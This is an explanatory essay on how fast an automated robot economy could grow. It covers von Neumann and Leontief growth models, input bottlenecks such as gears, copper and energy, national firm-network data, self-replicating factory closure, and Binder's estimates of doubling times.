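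Electricity is basic because it takes electricity to cook a restaurant meal, make steel or build a machine tool. Restaurant meals are not basic in a robot economy, because no machine needs them. Meals can't outgrow electricity forever, but the economy could make a thousand times as much electricity while its restaurants served the same number of meals.

Which goods are basic depends on who does the work. Human workers eat, so food goes indirectly into everything they make. For this reason, von Neumann counted workers' necessities among the inputs to production. Kurz and Salvadori (1998), in *The Dynamic Leontief Model and the Theory of Endogenous Growth*, similarly treat labor as something the economy makes out of what workers consume. When robots replace workers, much of the food, clothing and housing drops out of the core, while robots and the computers that run them enter it.

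Non-basic goods can still slow growth if they use up what the core makes. If consumers always took 30% of machinery output in the two-good economy, 70% would remain for new capital, so the growth rate would fall to 0.7/1.2 = 0.58 and doubling would take 14 months instead of 10. If consumers took a constant amount instead, their share would shrink with every doubling and the growth rate would climb back toward 0.83.

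Some non-basic industries have their own growth limits. Furniture makers who use oak can't expand faster than oak forests, but if no machine or power plant needs oak, the core can grow faster than furniture making. If steelmaking needed oak, the whole core would slow to the forests' growth rate.

Von Neumann excluded cases like the furniture industry by assuming that every process uses or makes at least a trace of every good. Otherwise, he explained, the economy might break into disconnected parts with different growth rates. In *Conditions for the Existence of a Balance Growth Solution*, Szyld (1985) studied Leontief's model without requiring every industry to depend on every other through current inputs. Balanced growth is still possible if each industry depends on all others for either current or capital inputs. If this condition fails, whether balanced growth is possible depends on how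 the overall growth rate compares with the rates that groups of industries would have on their own.

### From today's proportions to the fastest ones

Balanced growth also requires the right starting proportions. In the two-good economy, a third of all machines must be in power plants. Today's economy serves consumers, so it has far more shops and restaurants, and far fewer machine tool factories, than the fastest-growing mix would contain.

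Leontief's equation works badly when an economy starts with stocks in the wrong proportions, because it assumes that every industry always uses its full capacity. An economy with twice as many steel mills as it needs would have to use all that steel somehow. Okuyama, in *Dynamic input–output analysis*, describes how arbitrary starting stocks can make the equation give a negative output for some good. Leontief himself, whom Kurz and Salvadori quote, considered equations of this kind "too rigid a tool" for projecting real economic development.

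The remedy is to allow for idle capacity, as von Neumann's model does. Idle or divertible capacity could also support the first few doublings of robot production. The growth equation is therefore a poor guide to those early years, but it becomes more accurate as the surpluses run out.

Suppose a planner wants as many of certain goods as possible by some distant date. According to a result in economics called the turnpike theorem, the best plan shifts the economy toward the fastest-growing mix, keeps it close to that mix for most of the period, and turns to the desired goods only near the end. The theorem is named after toll highways, which Americans call turnpikes. A driver on a long trip should usually go out of the way to reach the highway and stay on it until near the destination, but on a short trip the detour isn't worth it.

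This is because each year away from the fastest-growing mix reduces growth by some percentage, and these losses compound. In some versions of the theorem, the total time that the best plan spends far from that mix has a fixed limit, however long the plan runs.

The theorem suggests that the two views of robot growth suit different time horizons. A planner who wanted as many humanoids as possible within a year or two would buy up existing gears, motors and steel and build little besides robots. With a ten-year horizon, the same planner would first put many of the robots to work on mines, power plants and machine tool factories.

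Expansion may have to start years ahead in industries far up the supply chain. Leontief used data on 52 industries to calculate what the American economy of the 1940s and 1950s would have needed to deliver an extra $1 million of machinery. Demand for metals became significant about eight years before delivery, because other industries needed metal for the equipment that would eventually help make the machinery. Demand for rubber and plastics became significant only about three years before delivery.

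There are two reasons to be careful with the turnpike theorem. First, it describes the best plan, which firms pursuing their own profits might not follow. Von Neumann showed that ordinary prices would lead firms to the most efficient mix, but only under assumptions that leave out all monetary complications. Second, production methods change over time. Keeler (1970) found in *A Twisted Turnpike* that, under suitable conditions, parts of the theory still hold when they do.

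### Adding gears to the example

Now suppose that machinery also needs gears. Each unit of machinery contains 0.01 units of gears, and each unit of gears made per year ties up 4 machines. Gears take five times as much capital to make as machinery does, but the economy needs very few of them. They add only 0.01 × 4 = 0.04 to the 1.2 machines that the economy already ties up for each machine it makes per year. The growth rate becomes

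*g* = 1/(0.8 + 0.4 + 0.04) = 1/1.24 = 0.81 per year.

Doubling takes about ten days longer than before. Gear factories hold only 3% of all machines, but their output still has to double as often as everything else in the core.

Suppose instead that nobody can expand gear production, and that machinery makers start out using an eighth of the available gears. Machinery output grows at 0.83 a year, since no machines go into new gear factories, and after three doublings, or two and a half years, it uses all the gears. Output then levels off at eight times its original rate, so the stock of machines still rises, but by the same number every year. The extra machines can make other goods, but they can't raise the output of machinery.

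If gear supply grows by 20% a year, the headroom lasts for ln 8/(0.83 − 0.18) = 3.2 years, where 0.18 is the continuous rate equivalent to 20% a year. By then, machinery output is 14 times its starting level. After that, machinery output and the power industry that supplies it can grow by only 20% a year, so the whole system ends up doubling every 3.8 years.

| Gear supply | Long-run growth rate (per year) | Doubling time of machinery output | Machinery output after ten years |
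|---|---|---|---|
| No gears needed | 0.83 | 10.0 months | about 4,200 times the start |
| Expands as fast as needed | 0.81 | 10.3 months | about 3,200 times |
| Grows 20% a year, eightfold headroom | 0.18 | 3.8 years | about 50 times |
| Fixed, eightfold headroom | 0 | none after three doublings | 8 times |

A cheap input slows growth very little unless its supply can't keep up, in which case it sets the growth rate of the whole core. Its price and share of total costs are poor predictors of which will happen. The machines needed to make gears would slow growth as much as the 20% limit does only if each unit of gears made per year tied up about 430 machines instead of 4.

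The scarce-inputs view is therefore right that expanding gear production would take only a small investment. But if gear makers expand successfully, the rest of the core, including machinery and power, must double every ten months along with gears. The scarce input only determines whether the other inputs can grow that fast.

The example doesn't explain why gear supply would be stuck at 20% growth. Once gears limit the system, the core needs only about 22% of its machinery output to keep expanding at that rate, so the other 78% could go to other uses, most obviously gear factories. If gear makers were short of machine tools or workers, a robot economy could supply both and the limit would disappear. A lasting limit has to come from something that more machines and robots can't provide quickly, such as a rare ore or a process that takes a long time.

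### How much depends on the assumptions

Most of the simplifications in the example affect how fast the core grows, but they don't allow its parts to grow at different rates. If machines wore out at 10% a year, for instance, the growth rate of the two-good economy would fall from 0.83 to 0.73, and doubling would take about 11 months, but machinery and power would still have to grow at the same rate. The same is true if consumers take part of the output or if new factories take time to build.

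The assumption that the economy can make more of every input matters far more. Kurz and Salvadori attribute long-run growth in Leontief's model to the absence of any input, such as land or labor, whose supply is fixed or grows at a rate set outside the model. They contrast this with Robert Solow's growth model, in which the economy can't produce labor. As capital grows relative to labor, each additional unit of capital adds less output. In the gear example the drop is abrupt, because an extra machine is fully useful until the gears run out and then adds nothing to machinery output.

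The abruptness and the rule that every part of the core must grow at the same rate both come from fixed recipes. Suppose gear supply grew by 20% a year while better designs cut the gears in each machine by 10% a year. Machinery output could then grow by a third every year, doubling every 2.4 years instead of the 3.8 it would take with unchanged designs. Gear supply would fall further behind machinery output each year.

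New technology would have to cut the number of gears needed per machine by much more than 10% a year to preserve a ten-month doubling time. If the gear supply is fixed and machinery makers can increase their use only eightfold, they reach the limit in two and a half years. Cutting gear use per machine by 10% a year would save 23% over that time, enough for less than half of one more doubling.

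## How large is the set of inputs that must grow together?

Once surpluses run out, production of every good in the connected core of an economy has to grow at the same rate. If that core contains a few dozen industries, a robot economy could grow without expanding most of today's economy. If it contains nearly everything, the scarce-inputs view stops being true soon after the surpluses are gone.

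### Mines and factories without hospitals

*The Economy Is a Graph, Not a Pipeline*, an essay from January 2026, argues that the core that must grow together could be much smaller than the whole economy. Its author, who posts as anithite, has a degree in mechatronics and has worked as a manufacturing engineer. In the essay's scenario, AI automates mining and manufacturing until these industries can make nearly all the machines they use. They could then keep growing even if nobody trained more doctors or built more houses. They would buy the few things they couldn't make, such as computer chips and rare earths, and employ some engineers, lawyers and lobbyists.

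The essay responds to *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* (2025), a post by the computer scientist Boaz Barak on the blog Windows on Theory. The post uses a formula for the most an economy can gain from automating only part of its work. This limit is separate from a shortage of parts, though people often confuse the two.

A reader raised the main objection in a reply to anithite's essay, arguing that nearly everything is within three steps of steel, concrete, copper wire and a long list of other staples, usually by many routes. A group of mines and factories in the Australian outback could therefore separate from the world economy only if it made almost all these staples about as cheaply as everyone else. By then it would be at least as large as a large country's economy and would contain most industries.

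anithite conceded that the core would be very big, but expected it to be far smaller than today's economy, and smaller even than today's manufacturing, which mostly makes consumer goods. It would need machine tools, wire, sheet metal, electric motors and too many other things to list. Chipmaking could wait. Better designs could also shorten the list. In a hydraulic robot joint, for example, a small motor can control a lot of power, so the robot needs smaller motors and less power electronics.

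Another reader noticed that the objection confuses needing steel and concrete with being needed to make them. Most of the economy uses these materials, but most of it isn't required to produce them. Hospital care, for instance, needs steel, but it is not a basic good once robots run the steel mills.

By the end of the exchange, the two sides were fairly close. Both expected the core to include a great variety of goods, but neither thought it had to include everything people buy today. The requirement to match world prices seems too strict. If the outback factories can't make bearings cheaply, they can buy them, and relying on purchases becomes a problem only when outside supply runs short.

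### What firms buy from each other

Tax offices and credit agencies collect data on which firms sell to which, and researchers have used it to map the sales networks of whole countries. They look for the largest group in which a chain of sales leads from every firm to every other firm. In Japan, this group includes a small loop among Toyota, its parts supplier Denso, and Toyota Industries.

*Hierarchical communities in the walnut structure of the Japanese production network* (Chakraborty, Kichikawa and colleagues, 2018) covers more than a million Japanese firms and finds about half of them in one mutually connected group. Another 21% sold to the group, directly or through other firms, but bought nothing from it, and about 26% bought from it but sold nothing back. Nearly all of these firms outside the group traded with it directly. An earlier study of Japan, *Large-scale structure of a nation-wide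 production network* (2008), found a similar share of firms in the mutually connected group.

The share was only 26% in Hungary, according to *Quantifying firm-level economic systemic risk from nation-wide supply networks* (Diem, Borsos and colleagues, 2021). It was 60% in Italy, according to *Italian Business-to-Business Invoicing Data* (Astuti and Piras, 2026), which covers nearly all the invoices that companies sent each other in 2019.

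| Country and year | Firms in the network | Sales that count as links | Share in the mutually connected group | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, 2006 | 1.01 million | Main suppliers and customers that firms named | 45.8% | *Large-scale structure of a nation-wide production network* |
| Japan, 2016 | 1.07 million | Main suppliers and customers that firms named | 49.7% | Chakraborty and colleagues |
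| Hungary, 2017 | 92,000 | Repeated sales, mostly large ones | 26% | Diem and colleagues |
| Italy, 2019 | 1.64 million | Any invoice | 60% | Astuti and Piras |

Much of the difference between countries probably comes from how researchers collected the data. According to *Firm-level production networks*, by Bacilieri, Borsos and colleagues, Hungarian firms in 2017 had to report only transactions above about $10,000. Hungary later lowered this threshold to almost zero. The average distance between two firms fell from 4.8 steps in 2015 to 2.9 in 2021 because the data now included small purchases that had previously gone unreported.

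The reader's estimate of three steps was about right, since the average is 2.8 in Ecuador and a little under four in Italy. But short distances are weak evidence that firms need each other. Bacilieri and colleagues ignored the direction of sales when they measured distance, so a florist and a steelmaker that sell to the same hotel are two steps apart, even though neither uses anything the other makes.

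Following the direction of sales, as Astuti and Piras did for Italy, doesn't solve the problem. The shortest route between two firms usually passes through a hub, a firm with very many trading partners. If a wholesaler buys paper and steel and sells steel to a gear maker, the data contain a path from the paper mill to the gear maker, even though the gear maker may never have bought any paper.

Even a direct sale doesn't prove that the buyer needed the product. A steelmaker may hire a caterer for its office party, and if the caterer buys a steel oven, both firms join the mutually connected group. The network also tracks firms, while the core consists of goods, so two rival bearing makers may both belong to the group although their customers need only one of them.

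The data also leave out some dependencies. A Hungarian factory may be unable to run without a Taiwanese chip, but a network of sales within Hungary doesn't include the chipmaker. These networks also leave out workers' need for food and housing. The share of firms in the group could therefore be higher or lower than the share of the economy that a robot economy would have to expand.

These networks are more useful for finding industries that don't need to grow with the rest. About 39% of Italian firms bought from the mutually connected group but sold nothing back to it, even indirectly. Most of them sold to no other company, so their customers must have been consumers, public bodies, sole traders or foreigners. Few of these firms are likely to belong to the core, apart from those that export machine parts.

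To separate necessary purchases from the rest, Diem and colleagues assumed that a firm that makes physical things needs everything it buys from other such firms but can temporarily do without most services. A tire factory, for example, can't work without rubber but can do without consultants for a while. They then simulated what would happen to the Hungarian economy if a given company failed and nobody replaced it.

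On this assumption, 32 of the 91,595 companies could each bring down about 23% of the country's production. They were in industries such as energy, chemicals, electronics, electrical equipment and machinery repair, and some were very small. About two-thirds of them depended on each other so heavily that the failure of one stopped the rest. When the researchers treated every purchase as essential, 66 companies could each bring down about 42% of production. No such group existed when they treated no purchase as essential.

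The same network of sales can therefore imply a large core, a small one or none, depending on which purchases are necessary. The researchers classified purchases as necessary or not by industry, which they acknowledge is a rough approximation. Their simulation covers sudden failures, which leave firms no time to redesign a product. A robot economy that grew over several years would have more time to find alternatives, but it would also have to replace machines that a factory can do without for a month.

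### What designers of self-copying factories chose to import

Engineers have approached the question by listing the parts of a factory and asking which of them the factory could make. A factory's closure is the share of its own parts and materials that it makes.

NASA's 1980 study *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* designed a factory for the Moon. A seed of about 100 tonnes would mine lunar soil, turn it into parts and build a second factory of the same size in about a year. The study cited earlier work on manufacturing in space, which had concluded that 90% to 96% closure was achievable, but for factories that made other products rather than copies of themselves. The remaining 4% to 10%, such as microelectronics, precision instruments and ball bearings, would come from Earth. These were called "vitamin parts", after the nutrients an organism needs in small amounts but can't make. They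 are light enough to send by rocket and hard to make on the Moon.

*Affordable, Rapid Bootstrapping of the Space Industry and Solar System Civilization* (Metzger et al., 2013) proposes starting with much lower closure. The first machines on the Moon would make crude metals and simple parts, and each new generation would make a wider range of things. Later generations would assemble their own circuit boards from imported chips, and would make chips only near the end.

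In their model, people send 12 tonnes of equipment to the Moon over about 20 years and end up with 156 tonnes, or 13 tonnes for each tonne sent. If they send 41 tonnes to speed up manufacturing, they end up with as much as 40,000 tonnes, or nearly 1,000 for each tonne sent. The difference between the results suggests the model is sensitive to its assumptions, and nobody has tested it with real equipment.

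The RepRap project, which Adrian Bowyer started at the University of Bath, built a usable 3D printer that prints many of its own plastic parts. *RepRap – the replicating rapid prototyper* (Jones, Haufe and colleagues, 2011) describes early versions that could make roughly half of their own parts, not counting nuts, bolts and other fasteners. Builders bought the motors, electronics, bearings and metal rods, which the project also calls "vitamins", and assembled the machine by hand.

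RepRap printers spread quickly despite this low closure. The project estimated that people had built about 4,500 in two and a half years. If they all descended from one machine, their number doubled every two and a half months. This was possible because 4,500 printers used a negligible share of the world's small motors. The case illustrates the scarce-inputs view and shows that closure has little effect on growth while outside supply is plentiful.

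A closure figure depends heavily on where the designer draws the system's boundary. In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004), Freitas and Merkle survey dozens of designs, including wooden blocks that Lionel Penrose made in the 1950s. When someone shakes a tray of these blocks, a hooked pair can make loose blocks hook together in the same way. This copying works only because a carpenter has already cut the blocks to the right shape. A robot that assembles other robots from finished arms and legs similarly relies on parts it did not make.

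The degree of closure also depends on whether it is measured by weight or by cost. An 80 kg robot that contains 800 g of imported electronics is 99% closed by weight, but the electronics could be a large part of its cost. If the robot can't work without them, the factory can't build working robots once imports stop, even though it makes the other 99% itself.

### Why the last few percent are the hardest

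According to the NASA study, full closure is difficult mainly because when designers find a part that the factory can't make, they have to add a machine to make it. Some of the new machine's parts may require still more machines. Adding a bearing plant, for example, calls for grinding machines, which need abrasives and precise measuring instruments. The process ends only when every addition can be made with equipment already in the design.

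Designers begin with beams, casings and other heavy, simple parts, which raise closure quickly. The parts they put off tend to need very pure materials, very fine tolerances or many specialized machines. A chip plant adds almost nothing to a factory's output by weight, but it may be more complicated than the rest of the factory.

Many of these plants also have a minimum practical size. A modern chip plant makes far more chips than a 100-tonne lunar factory could use. This problem shrinks as the system grows, because a robot industry that makes millions of machines a year can use the full output of a bearing plant or a chip plant. High closure should therefore be easier to reach for a large industrial economy on Earth than for a small seed on the Moon.

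A robot economy on Earth also wouldn't have to invent missing industries. The world economy imports nothing, so its closure is already 100%, and the robot economy's owners could expand existing chip and bearing plants along with everything else. The lunar studies had to minimize launch weight, so importing chips was an obvious choice. On Earth, leaving chipmaking out of the core mostly postpones a difficult expansion.

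### What 95% closure allows

Let *c* be a system's closure by weight, *X* its yearly output in tonnes and *M* the weight of parts and materials it imports each year. Then

*M* = (1 − *c*)*X*, or *X* = *M*/(1 − *c*).

At 95% closure, each imported tonne supports 1/0.05 = 20 tonnes of output, and at 99% it supports 100 tonnes. This is a large advantage for a lunar base, which has to pay for rockets, and for a country that has trouble buying foreign parts.

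High closure doesn't let output grow faster than imports. A system that keeps closure at 95%, importing 5% of its materials, must double its imports to double its output. If the supply of imports grows by 20% a year, this system has the same long-run growth rate as one that imports half its materials, though it makes more from each year's supply.

Output can outgrow imports only while closure rises. The table shows the closure the system would need if it started at 95% and doubled its output every year.

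| Year | Output, compared with the start | Closure needed if imports stay constant | Closure needed if imports grow 20% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1× | 95% | 95% |
| 1 | 2× | 97.5% | 97% |
| 3 | 8× | 99.4% | 98.9% |
| 5 | 32× | 99.8% | 99.6% |
| 10 | 1,024× | 99.995% | 99.97% |

If imports stay constant, the system has to halve the imported share of its output every year, and the remaining imports are likely to be the hardest to make. One large step could also remove the limit. If chips were the only import and the robot economy learned to make them, closure would jump to 100%.

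Average closure can mislead when a system has several imports. Suppose a system imports bearings equal to 4% of its output and chips equal to 1%. If it starts making its own bearings, its closure rises from 95% to 99%, and each imported tonne supports 100 tonnes of output instead of 20. But if the chip supply was limiting growth, output still can't grow any faster. Engineers need to work on the import that will run short first, even if it is the smallest.

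anithite's plan to put off chipmaking could work for years if the core starts out using only a tiny share of the world's chips, because it could then grow a lot before the chip supply limited it.

### Why automating part of the economy has a different limit

The formula in Barak's post looks almost the same as the one for closure. If an industry makes up a share *x* of the economy, fully automating it can multiply total output by at most 1/(1 − *x*). Barak estimates that automating all software work, about 2% of the American economy, would raise output by about 2%. Cognitive work as a whole makes up at least 30%, so automating it could multiply output by 1/0.7, an increase of about 43%. Barak adds that the gain could be larger if AI also made other industries more productive, for instance through new inventions.

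The formula follows from fixed proportions. Suppose people spend a share *x* of their working time on tasks that machines take over, and the machines do those tasks λ times as fast. Work that used to take one hour now takes (1 − *x*) + *x*/λ hours. Even if the machines are infinitely fast, people still need 1 − *x* hours for the other tasks, so they can produce at most 1/(1 − *x*) times as much. Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law, which describes how much a program gains from speeding up one part of it.

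With *x* at 95%, the formula gives 20, the same number as for 95% closure. When 95% of work is automated, output can't exceed 20 times its original level, as long as the number of people doing the remaining 5% is fixed and they become no more productive. A system with 95% closure has no such limit, because it can make twice as much by importing twice as much.

The automation formula also assumes that more of one good is useless without more of everything else. Suppose that machinery makes up 30% of an economy and its output grows a thousandfold, while nothing else grows. At the original prices, total output would be about 300 times as large. Under the formula, it would be only 1.43 times as large, because people who want machines and haircuts in fixed proportions would have no use for most of the machines. But factories that use machines to make more machines could use many of the extra ones,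 even if the number of haircuts stayed the same.

Standard measures of GDP would fall between these figures. As machines became cheaper, statisticians would give them less weight, so GDP might grow slowly even while the number of robots doubled every year. GDP and robot production forecasts can therefore differ enormously without contradicting each other.

Many economists expect the parts of the economy that are hard to automate to hold back growth for a long time. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, call these parts weak links. According to Coey, in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, their figures suggest that AI will raise output by about 4% by 2040, and that a growth explosion might become detectable only after 2100. Restrepo (2025) reaches a very different conclusion by assuming that AI can do all economically valuable work. Growth then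 depends only on automating the tasks essential to it, and people can keep doing the others without slowing the economy. Once AI does all the essential tasks, output grows with the supply of computing power.

anithite accepts that 1/(1 − *x*) will be the limit at first, and expects it to stop applying once machines can make nearly everything they need. This is a reasonable position if *x* refers to work inside the core. Doctors and barbers then drop out of the calculation, but any human work that the core still requires remains in it.

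Even a small amount of such work would limit growth. If people had to do 2% of the work in the core, and everyone who used to work there moved to those tasks, output could rise 50-fold, which is fewer than six doublings. Human labor would then act like an imported part whose supply doesn't grow. For example, anithite says that wiring harnesses, the bundles of flexible cable in cars and machines, still require human labor. Some electric car makers avoid part of this work by using rigid metal conductors, which machines can stack and bolt together.

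## Which inputs set the speed when all of industry expands?

The estimate of yearly doubling in Part 1 of Damon Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion* already assumes that mines, steelworks, power plants and machine makers all grow together. With today's production methods, that pace is limited by the buildings and equipment the economy ties up across many industries at once, not by any single input.

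### Turning national accounts into a growth rate

Binder put American data into the growth equation that von Neumann and Leontief developed. The 2017 input-output tables showed how much of each input 398 industries use to make their products. The government's accounts of fixed assets gave the value of each industry's buildings and equipment and how fast they wear out. These accounts leave out public property that private industry depends on, so Binder added about $7 trillion of roads, water systems and public power utilities to $27 trillion of private capital.

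Wear adds a term to the equation:

*x* = *Ax* + *Dx* + *gBx*

Here *Dx* is the output used each year to replace worn-out capital. Equipment typically loses 10% to 20% of its value a year, and buildings lose 2% to 4%.

Binder replaced human workers with two new industries, one that makes robots and another that runs data centers. A robot costs $30,000 and works around the clock, so it replaces about four full-time workers. Binder uses Joe Carlsmith's 2020 estimate that 10¹⁵ operations per second are plausibly enough to match a human brain. On that estimate, a server that costs $425,000, including its share of a data center, can do the mental work of about 130 workers.

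| How long plants run | Maximum growth rate (per year) | Doubling time of total output |
|---|---|---|
| Current hours | 0.56 | 1.2 years |
| Full production within existing shifts | 0.72 | 12 months |
| Emergency hours: day and night, with pauses for maintenance | 0.79 | 11 months |
| All 168 hours of the week, without any pause | 1.26 | 7 months |

Binder expects a robot economy to fall between the last two rows. Robots could change tools faster than people do, but machines would still need to cool and cutting tools would still wear out.

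The US is not unusual. Binder used cruder tables and treated labor as free, and found rates between 0.39 in Germany and 0.68 in France, with the US at 0.54. Britain and Ireland came out higher, but their figures look unreliable. Ireland's, for example, include profits that multinationals book there without owning much physical capital in the country.

These are maximum rates, not forecasts. A forum user who reposted an interview with Binder (Moorhouse 2026, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*) commented that Binder's analyses show that an industrial explosion is possible but reveal very little about how likely it is. The calculation measures how fast growth could be if everything in the core had to expand and could do so. It assumes that every industry can expand as fast as the others, at its 2017 capital cost, so it can't show which inputs will run short.

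### Longer hours help every year

Emergency hours raise the growth rate permanently, because each machine makes more every year for as long as it lasts. If plants run *u* times as long, they need only 1/*u* as much capital for the same yearly output, so *B* becomes *B*/*u*. The table *A* stays the same, since building a car takes as much steel at night as during the day. In the earlier two-good economy, running all machines 1.4 times as long would raise the growth rate from 1/1.2 = 0.83 to 1.4/1.2 = 1.17.

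Diverting supplies from other industries gives the robot economy only a one-time boost. If robot makers buy steel that carmakers would have used, the robot economy starts out larger, but its machines reproduce no faster afterward. Part 2 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* shows that investing a larger share of existing output raises the robot economy's level of output but not its long-run growth rate.

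Over ten years at current hours, an economy growing at 0.56 a year would become about 270 times as big. Starting twice as large would bring it to 540 times the original size, while working emergency hours would bring it to 2,700 times.

The gain from longer hours is uncertain, though. The Census Bureau's survey of plant capacity covers only manufacturing, so Binder used employment statistics for the weekly hours of mines (46) and building sites (40). Those figures seem to measure one worker's hours, and many large mines already run day and night with several crews, so the rate of 1.26 is probably too high. Machines that run longer may also wear out sooner. If wear rose in proportion to output, the rate would fall by about 0.025 at emergency hours and by about 0.09 for a full 168-hour week.

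### What the fastest-growing economy would make

The calculation also gives the mix of industries that grows fastest.

| Industry | Share of output today | Share in the fastest-growing mix |
|---|---|---|
| Construction | 4.7% | 19.5% |
| Machinery | 1.1% | 17.1% |
| Primary metals | 0.6% | 6.7% |
| Fabricated metals | 1.0% | 6.4% |
| Electronics | 1.1% | 6.4% |
| Motor vehicles | 1.8% | 6.2% |
| Robots | – | 1.4% |
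| Data centers | – | 0.5% |

The first six industries make up about 10% of American output now and would make up 62% in the fastest-growing mix. Machinery's share would grow 16-fold and primary metals' share 11-fold. Binder warns against taking these shares literally because they are based on current prices, which would change a lot during such a shift.

In a robot economy, construction would be about 14 times as large as robot manufacturing. This fits the observation behind the scarce-inputs view that robots need few materials. But the mines, factories and power plants where the robots work need far more, and these facilities have to double too.

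### Changing one input at a time

If one input set the pace, making it more expensive would slow the whole economy sharply, while changes to the others would have little effect. Binder tested several inputs this way, at emergency hours.

| Change | Maximum growth rate (per year) | Doubling time of total output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.79 | 11 months |
| Robots and computing cost ten times as much | 0.46 | 18 months |
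| Copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines need 20 times the capital | 0.75 | 11 months |
| Iron, gold, silver and other ore mines need 20 times the capital | 0.64 | 13 months |
| Oil and gas extraction needs 5 times the capital | 0.58 | 14 months |
| All mining and drilling needs 5 times the capital | 0.50 | 17 months |
| All mining and drilling needs 20 times the capital | 0.17 | 4.2 years |
| Nuclear power replaces fossil fuels | 0.50 | 17 months |
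| Solar power with four hours of batteries replaces fossil fuels | 0.45 | 18 months |

In the table, a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips lengthens the doubling time from 11 months to 18. Growth is still very fast, but over six years the economy grows 16-fold instead of more than 100-fold. The table therefore doesn't support Binder's claim, in the August 2026 essay, that even this increase would not affect the growth rate significantly.

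A tenfold increase may also be too small a test for computing. Carlsmith's plausible range for the computing power AI needs spans four orders of magnitude, so AI could need much more than ten times what Binder assumes. Binder, commenting on the series as djbinder, agreed that a thousandfold increase could slow growth sharply, but expected the slowdown to be short because the cost of running AI keeps falling.

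**Metals.** Mining makes up only about 1% of output, according to Binder, so even large increases in its costs would barely slow overall growth. Copper is the bulk metal most likely to cause problems. Mines dug ore with about 2% copper in 1900 and now dig ore with about 0.5%. Halving the grade means processing twice as much rock for each tonne of metal, so Binder assumes it also doubles the capital needed per tonne.

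The world has mined about 800 million tonnes of copper, and nearly all of it is still in use. Doubling the world's capital stock would therefore take roughly another 800 million tonnes. By then, new mines would be working ore with 0.37% copper and would need 1.4 times as much capital per tonne as today's mines. That multiple would rise to 2 at five times today's capital stock and to 3.3 at ten times. Iron mines would need at most 1.4 times as much capital per tonne as today, even at ten times the current capital stock.

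Copper therefore has little effect on the growth rate for the first few doublings, but its total quantity is a more serious problem. Ten times today's capital stock would contain about 8 billion tonnes of copper if designs stayed the same, while estimates of all copper resources, including undiscovered ones, are 5 or 6 billion tonnes. Below a grade of about 0.1%, copper atoms are dispersed within ordinary rock instead of forming separate mineral grains, and extracting them would take an estimated 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. A robot economy would start well below today's capital stock, so it could double several times before reaching this limit, but it would eventually reach it if it kept doubling.

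The world has extracted about 1.6 trillion barrels of oil and could recover about 1.5 trillion more. Binder estimates that roughly a third of past consumption went into building today's capital stock. Doubling that stock would take 700 billion to 1 trillion barrels, including the oil that vehicles and chemical plants would use in the meantime. A capital stock five times today's would take 2.5 to 3.5 trillion, which is more than could still be recovered. Natural gas could support growth to about ten times today's stock. Coal could support even more growth, but burning that much would be catastrophic for the climate.

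A robot economy that grew for long would thus have to switch from fossil fuels to other energy sources. Solar and nuclear plants need more capital than fossil plants for the same output, so they lower the growth rate to 0.45 or 0.50, even at the lower costs forecast for 2030. A reader pointed out, and Binder accepted, that four hours of battery storage won't keep a factory running through the night. Adding enough storage for continuous operation would slow growth further with today's battery technology.

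### How long each industry takes to replace itself

In Part 4 of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder looked for the limiting industry more directly, by calculating payback times. An industry's payback time is how long its capital takes to produce enough output to replace itself, counting indirect inputs. The economy can't grow faster than 1 divided by the longest payback time, because an industry that takes two years to replace itself can't expand by more than half its size per year, even if everything else is available without limit.

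Actual growth can be much slower than this limit, as it is in the two-good economy. Machinery has a payback time of 0.8 years, which limits growth to 1/0.8 = 1.25 per year, and power has a payback time of 0.4 years, which limits growth to 2.5 per year. The economy grows at only 0.83 per year because its machines have to replace both the machine factories and the power plants.

For the full American economy, Binder used emergency hours and removed offices and other capital that serves only human workers. With fossil fuels, this raised the maximum growth rate from 0.79 to 1.15. Binder then repeated the calculation for an economy that runs on electricity from large solar farms.

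| Industry | Payback time, current energy | Limit on growth (per year) | Payback time, solar electricity | Limit on growth (per year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oil and gas extraction | 0.111 years | 9.0 | 0.011 years | 89 |
| Electric power | 0.082 years | 12.3 | 1.57 years | 0.64 |
| Machine tools | 0.079 years | 12.6 | 0.079 years | 12.6 |
| Iron and steel | 0.050 years | 20 | 0.053 years | 19 |
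| Computing | 0.028 years | 36 | 0.028 years | 36 |
| **Whole economy** | | **1.15** | | **0.48** |

With current energy sources, even the slowest industry, oil and gas extraction, is far from setting the speed of expansion. It could replace its own capital in about six weeks, while the economy as a whole takes 1/1.15 = 0.87 years, or more than ten months. The rest of that time goes into replacing machine shops, steelworks, trucks, roads and hundreds of other kinds of capital, each of which takes a small part of the economy's output.

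Binder confirmed this by making energy free in the model. The maximum growth rate rose from 1.15 to only about 1.5, which shortens the doubling time from a little over seven months to five and a half. Machine tools, steel and the other capital goods then limited growth. Making steel or machine tools free would probably raise growth even less, since their payback times are shorter.

With solar power, the power industry nearly determines the economy's growth rate by itself. The whole economy takes 1/0.48 = 2.1 years to replace its capital, and the power industry alone takes 1.57 years. Better solar panels would therefore speed up growth far more than better steelworks. If energy became free, the solar and fossil-fueled economies would be nearly the same, so improving solar power could in principle raise the growth rate from 0.48 to near 1.5 per year.

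The solar figure is less certain than the fossil one. In Part 1, Binder found a rate of 0.61 for solar power without batteries at 2023 costs. The later economy has less capital to replace, so its growth rate should be higher than 0.61, but it is lower. The result evidently depends a lot on how Binder models the solar farms and the switch from fuel to electricity.

The two columns suggest different strategies for expanding inputs. In the fossil economy, planners have to expand many industries together, and improving any one of them brings a modest gain. In the solar economy, they still have to expand everything, but most of the remaining opportunity to speed up growth lies in one input.

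### Waiting for factories to open

Construction lag is the delay between committing materials to new capacity and getting output from it. In a slow-growing economy, a two-year wait for a factory adds about 10% to its cost in interest. In an economy that doubles every ten months, the same materials could have more than quadrupled in those two years if builders had put them to use at once.

Suppose that each unit of capital makes *k* units of new capital a year, which then take some time to enter service. The capital that enters service today comes from output that the economy made one lag ago. At that time, its capital stock was smaller by a factor of e^(−*g*·lag). The growth rate is therefore

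*g* = *k* · e^(−*g*·lag)

With *k* = 0.79 and a lag of half a year, *g* is 0.59, because 0.79 × e^(−0.59 × 0.5) = 0.59. The lag raises the doubling time from 11 months to 14. Binder's full model, with the same lag for all buildings and equipment, gives a rate of 0.58. A half-year lag therefore slows growth about as much as a fivefold increase in the capital cost of oil and gas.

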